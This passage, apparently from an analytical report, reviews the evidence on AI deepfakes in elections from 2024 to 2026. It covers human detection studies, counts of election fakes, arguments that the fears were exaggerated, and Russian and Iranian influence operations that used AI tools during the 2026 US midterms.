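*Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) used material closer to propaganda. Reviewers judged about 16,000 generated and 1,800 real videos of crises, with three people assessing each one. An answer of "uncertain" counted as wrong. The table compares the results with those for cloned voices.

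| Study | Material | Correct on fakes | Correct on real items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groh and colleagues | Presidents' speeches, video with AI voice | 72% | 86% |
| Barrington and colleagues | Cloned voices of ordinary people | 61% | 67% |
| Müller and Choong | Voices from commercial tools | 61% | 64% |
| *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* | Crisis videos | 60% | 72% |

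On these figures, people now catch fake video about as rarely as fake audio. The gap has probably narrowed, but the studies used different participants, tasks and subject matter. A burning street may be easier to fake than a president because it has no familiar face or voice to reproduce. Xue and colleagues also played their clips without sound, which removed a possible source of errors that could give a fake away. A firmer answer would require repeating Groh and colleagues' experiments with current tools.

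Audio still has a practical advantage on the phone, where nobody expects a picture, but deepfake video can now deceive people in private calls too. Müller and Choong mention a fraud in which a deepfake video call cost the victims $25 million. In *Experts Disagree on How to Fight AI Disinformation* (2026), 54 experts rated the threat from video deepfakes at 6.19 out of 7 and the threat from audio at 5.91, though the sample was too small to reliably distinguish most such ratings.

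### Does a convincing fake change minds?

The detection tests cannot show which medium persuades better, because someone can believe a recording is genuine without changing their vote. The few persuasion experiments that Groh and colleagues review mostly compare video with text. A deepfake of a Dutch politician was no more persuasive than its words alone, and a deepfake of Barack Obama was more likely to leave viewers uncertain than to mislead them. In the one experiment that included audio, people found three false news stories more credible as videos than as text or audio, which goes against Microsoft's ranking.

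Fake video may also spread further than fake audio. *Unmasking Illusions* (2024) describes a study in which people were more vulnerable to video deepfakes than to audio ones, and more willing to share them. Willingness to share matters when a fake depends on the public to spread it, but not for a robocall, because the caller chooses who hears it.

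## Were the fears of election deepfakes exaggerated?

The fear that deepfakes would deceive voters on a mass scale in 2024 was exaggerated. Researchers with no AI products to sell found fairly few such fakes and could not show that any had changed a national result. Their counts are much weaker evidence about slower harms, such as a general loss of trust. Campaigns and foreign states have used AI more heavily since 2024. Its use in the 2026 US midterms was well documented, but there was still very little evidence that it affected voters.

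### What researchers counted in 2024

For *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed every case in *WIRED* magazine's database of AI use in the year's elections worldwide. They judged whether someone had meant to deceive and, if so, what a similar fake would have cost without AI. They found no deceptive intent in 39 of the 78 cases. Most of the 22 campaigning cases, for example, were attempts to improve campaign material. One Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis typed messages that a clone of his voice read to voters.

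In the other 39 cases, someone intended to deceive people. Four were financial scams that used politicians' faces, and the remaining 35 were political deceptions. Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that in each case a photo editor, video editor or voice actor could have produced something similar for no more than a few hundred dollars.

Their sample came from *WIRED*'s list, so it shared that list's gaps and errors. They thought 78 cases was surprisingly few and accepted that many might be missing, though a list kept by the German Marshall Fund, which started in September 2023, had only 133. Some of *WIRED*'s entries were also wrong, including a video that featured a hired actor and no AI. Like Microsoft's log, such lists probably undercount fakes that people received in private.

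Other counts compared AI fakes with conventional ones. Kapoor and Narayanan cite the News Literacy Project, an American education group, which found cheap fakes seven times as often as AI-generated content in its collection of falsehoods about the US election. In Bangladesh the ratio was more than twenty to one. A convincing AI fake could be mistaken for a conventional one, but such errors would have to be very common to reverse these ratios.

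In May 2024, the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, reported signs of AI interference in 19 of the 112 national elections since January 2023, according to TechInformed. It then confirmed just 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes in the UK general election that July, according to IET's *Researchers find no evidence that AI-generated content impacted recent European elections* (2024). The American campaign produced far more, though CETaS still called the volume "relatively moderate", according to Gilbert + Tobin's *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections* (2024).

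The Alan Turing Institute told a committee of the British Parliament in written evidence that it had found no conclusive evidence that AI-generated falsehoods meaningfully affected any election result in 2024. One reason, it said, was that AI accounted for little of the misleading material compared with other sources, such as false statements by politicians and influencers. Another was that people who saw deepfakes often already agreed with their message, so the fakes reinforced partisan divisions but did little to sway undecided voters.

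Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, published the lowest figure in *What We Saw on Our Platforms During 2024's Global Elections* (2024), a review by Nick Clegg, then its president of global affairs. According to Axios' *Elections dodge deepfake threat* (2024), AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of the misinformation that Meta's outside fact-checkers rated during major elections. The comparison slightly favors Meta, because the AI items had to concern politics or society while the total apparently covered misinformation on any subject. AI's share of political falsehoods alone could therefore have been higher. Fact-checkers also see only part of what circulates, and Meta, like Microsoft, develops AI itself.

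These counts have different weaknesses but broadly agree. *AI-pocalypse Now?* (Carr and Köhler, 2024), an analysis for the Munich Security Conference, also concluded that AI disinformation had been less common and less influential than most people expected. It found that AI was used more heavily in Pakistan, Indonesia and India, where it produced messages from the candidates themselves.

### The case that the fears were overblown

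Simon and Altay argue in *Generative AI and elections* that the low counts were not luck, because fakes face obstacles that better technology does not remove. A fake has no effect unless someone sees it, and producing more fakes does not increase the total attention available. During a campaign, each fake competes for that attention with many other messages and with entertainment.

Deepfakes do not create more demand for misinformation. Research reviewed by Simon and Altay finds that most people see little misinformation online, and that a small group with strong motives to look for it sees most of it. Those people already have plenty to choose from, so extra supply would matter only if some people wanted falsehoods and could not find them.

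Better-quality fakes may not help propagandists much either. They have had Photoshop for decades and still often use an old picture with a false caption, because that is good enough for an audience that likes the message. Simon and Altay add that people rely heavily on the source. A blurry phone video shared by the BBC will have more influence than a polished one from an unknown account, and AI cannot easily give that account the BBC's reputation.

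They are also sceptical that AI can persuade by tailoring messages to each voter. They cite experiments by Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts in which political messages written by GPT-4, an OpenAI language model from 2023, persuaded people, but tailored messages did no better than generic ones. Researchers find much larger effects when they ask people how persuasive a message is than when they measure whether opinions changed, partly because people give high ratings to messages they already agree with. Hackenburg and Margetts tested written messages from an older model, so their results are weak evidence about a long conversation with a current chatbot.

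The argument from demand works best against the idea that deepfakes win over opponents. It works less well for turnout, which is the more plausible way the Slovak recording could have mattered. Kapoor and Narayanan say their analysis may apply best to polarised, close contests in which the main parties can reach voters equally well. Simon and Altay accept that AI content could matter more where little other information circulates. A local race that no newspaper covers fits that description better than a presidential election.

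A damaging fake can be made with little technology. In late October 2024, a video spread online that appeared to show an election worker in Bucks County, Pennsylvania, illegally destroying ballots. The county's board of elections and local police quickly announced that it was fraudulent. *AI and the 2024 Election Part III*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, calls the video a deepfake, but anyone could have staged such a scene with a camera and some printed paper, without imitating a famous face or voice. The video also matched what people who already suspected fraud expected.

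R Street concludes from the Bucks County case that the job of exposing fakes about vote counting falls to officials, because no one else has the strong incentive that a campaign has to expose a fake attacking its candidate. R Street generally prefers public debate to government rulings on truth, but it considered the official response in Bucks County necessary.

### Did the warnings prevent the harm?

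A reasonable forecast can turn out wrong because people act on it. R Street itself partly credits preparation for the limited effect of deepfakes in 2024. AI companies restricted their tools, detection improved, and voters, journalists and officials had heard about deepfakes for months. When Donald Trump posted fake images in August 2024 suggesting that Taylor Swift and her fans supported him, users immediately questioned them. Swift later endorsed Kamala Harris and said the fakes had contributed to her decision to make her vote public.

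New laws did less to limit election deepfakes. Twenty states had restrictions on AI in political communications, fifteen of them passed in 2024, but R Street found no documented case of enforcement. In Indiana, Mike Braun's campaign for governor aired an ad with an altered image of his opponent's rally and without the disclaimer that state law required. The campaign then added the disclaimer and kept airing the ad without penalty. Foreign propagandists had even less reason than domestic campaigns to obey these laws.

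Kapoor and Narayanan partly answer the argument that preparation prevented the harm. People also predicted waves of AI falsehoods when OpenAI announced its GPT-2 language model in 2019, before the 2020 US election, and when Meta released its LLaMA model in 2023. Those waves did not come either, although the public had heard far fewer warnings. But the tools of 2019 were much worse, so the lack of trouble then is weak evidence about later tools. Warnings about AI may also have made people suspicious of AI fakes in particular, which would help explain why cheap fakes did better. The 2024 evidence is not enough to separate the effect of the warnings from the effects of weak technology and low demand.

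### What the counts could not detect

The Council on Foreign Relations' *Are the U.S. Midterms Vulnerable to Foreign Meddling?* says it is "notoriously difficult to determine" whether any influence operation has swung an election, because so many other things affect voters' behaviour. American government investigations have therefore concentrated on how common the operations are and how they work. Because the effects are so hard to measure, the absence of proven ones is less reassuring than it sounds. Like Microsoft's log, it is stronger evidence against mass deception than against a small local effect.

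Deepfakes can do harm without changing votes. In its May 2024 report, CETaS warned of harassment through deepfakes and of a "degraded and polarised information space", according to TechInformed. If a candidate leaves politics after someone circulates fake sexual images of her, she and her voters are seriously harmed, even if the images persuaded nobody. Another danger is the "liar's dividend", which lets a politician dismiss a genuine recording as AI because everyone knows that footage can be faked. Kapoor and Narayanan call both non-consensual images and the liar's dividend real dangers but leave them out of their analysis, so their conclusion that political misinformation "is not an AI problem" does not mean that AI does politics no harm.

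Evidence on trust is mixed. R Street points out that the share of voters who thought the election was well run rose from 59% in 2020 to 88% in 2024. It concedes that most of the rise came from Republicans, whose candidate had won, so the figure measures satisfaction with the result more than trust in what people see online. In the voice-detection games that Müller and Choong compared, players had become more likely to reject genuine recordings. That finding is closer to the feared loss of trust, though it comes from games rather than an election.

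Alarm about deepfakes may itself add to the distrust, since a voter who hears that any video could be fake may stop believing real ones. According to UKTN's *AI content amplified harmful narratives in year of elections, report claims* (2024), CETaS feared that AI threats and the hype around them were together eroding trust in information.

### Does cheaper production matter?

AI could also help propagandists by letting them produce more, even if each item is no more convincing. Kapoor and Narayanan's cost estimates do not rule this out. If a fake costs $300 to make by hand, a hundred cost $30,000, which a state can easily afford. Making ten thousand by hand would cost $3 million and need a large staff, so AI makes production on that scale more practical.

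Kapoor and Narayanan reply that AI makes falsehoods easier to produce but not to distribute, and that distribution is the main obstacle. Taizi Flood supports their argument, since the network posted a huge amount and had almost no audience. The argument is less convincing when AI also helps with distribution. In October 2026 OpenAI reported an Iranian operation that had placed almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets around the world. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes how the operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write their copy. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, said the copy seemed authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish.

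This case complicates Simon and Altay's argument about sources. AI could not create a trusted newspaper, but it helped the Iranians use the reputation of existing ones. Without it, they would have needed fluent writers who could keep up seven identities. Publication is a measure of reach, though, and does not show how many people read the stories, let alone believed them. The Record, in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026), reported that the same operation's AI-written social media comments seemed to attract little attention.

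OpenAI also reported on a Russian operation that ran a front research centre in Latin America and used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents. According to OpenAI, some of the operation's claims spread widely enough that officials had to deny them. An official denial is stronger evidence of impact than a view count, because it shows that someone in government thought the claim worth answering. However, it does not show that the public believed the claim, and it can expose people to a false claim they had never heard.

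### The elections of 2025 and 2026

By 2025 AI fakes had more varied uses. CETaS found that people had misused AI in that year's elections for financial scams, attempts to reduce turnout, and more sophisticated disinformation that was harder to debunk. Some political parties made the problem worse. CETaS also described attempts to plant false material where chatbots would pick it up, which Microsoft reported the same year.

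The possible damage from poisoned chatbots depends on how many voters ask them for information. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a Pew Research Center survey in which only 8% of US adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. Kevin Greene, a researcher at Princeton, tested chatbots on practical questions about voting and found that most answered accurately 92 to 95% of the time, with worse results in Spanish. An error rate of 5 to 8% is high for questions about where and when to vote, but ordinary chatbot mistakes could account for it without foreign interference.

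The largest documented increase was domestic. Campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 midterms, more than 3,000 times the 2024 total, according to Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*. The multiple is so large mainly because campaigns spent so little in 2024, which it implies was less than about $63,000. Republican-affiliated groups produced 90% of the advertisements. Etzioni had warned of a tsunami before 2024, and something like it arrived in 2026, at least in volume. But AI-generated advertisements are not necessarily deceptive, and spending on them does not show that they worked.

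Russia also used AI against candidates in the midterms. In October 2026 Senator Mark Warner and Representative Jim Himes, Democrats on the two congressional intelligence committees, described a classified US intelligence report. According to Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026), they said Moscow was using AI tools to spread disinformation and undermine trust in individual candidates and the elections. The agencies had found no proven attempt to hack the voting system or campaign networks.

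One set of Russian videos showed deepfakes of Robert De Niro, Julia Roberts and Cher urging people not to vote for Democrats. Bot Blocker, a project that tracks pro-Russian bots, attributed them to a network called Matryoshka, which posted clips on X under the logos of real news outlets, much as Storm-1679 had done in 2024. Posts from the Russian bots appeared to get tens or hundreds of thousands of views, but Bloomberg found that fake engagement had inflated the numbers, which made failed posts look successful. A clip could reach 200,000 views in its first hour and then gain no more, with hardly any likes or reposts.

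Storm-1516, the Russian group behind the hit-and-run video about Harris, may have done better. On 20 October videos appeared on X that falsely accused James Talarico, a Texas Democrat running for the Senate, of sexual assault. Meduza describes the videos as deepfakes. Researchers from Clemson and the companies Graphika and Alethea identified the network that spread them, and one post got more than 1.3 million views. If those views came from real people, the post reached far more than the tens of thousands who saw the Russian deepfake of Harris in 2024, but the number needs checking given Bloomberg's findings about X. The accusation closely resembles the one against Tim Walz two years earlier, which suggests that the group had updated its tools more than its stories.

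Walker (2026) reported in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* that experts worried voters would begin to doubt genuine material. In survey data that Bode and Groome describe, election officials worried most about the accuracy of AI-generated election content and its effect on public trust. These fears are informed, but like the forecasts before 2024, they do not measure harm.

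Assessments published after the 3 November vote did not settle the question. Bode and Groome reported on a meeting of researchers held days before the election and wrote that fundamental questions remained about AI's reliability and effectiveness. In late November, Amos (2026) was still asking in *Campaigns spent millions on AI in election advertising* whether the advertisements had worked.

The public also had less official evidence than in 2024. The second Trump administration has rolled back many of earlier administrations' measures against foreign influence, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. In October, *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported weaker cooperation between the federal government and its state and industry partners. In 2024 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence had publicly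 attributed the staged hit-and-run video to Russian influence actors. In 2026 much of what Americans learned about the intelligence agencies' view came from two Democratic politicians describing a document that the public could not read.

Technology companies and independent monitors still publish reports on the threat, and *AI Is Changing Foreign Election Influence* (Tisler, 2026) relies on them for a "glimpse" of how foreign states are changing their tactics. But companies mainly see activity on their own products, and private researchers cannot intercept a foreign agency's communications. With fewer official investigators, a fall in exposed operations would no longer be good evidence that foreign states were doing less.
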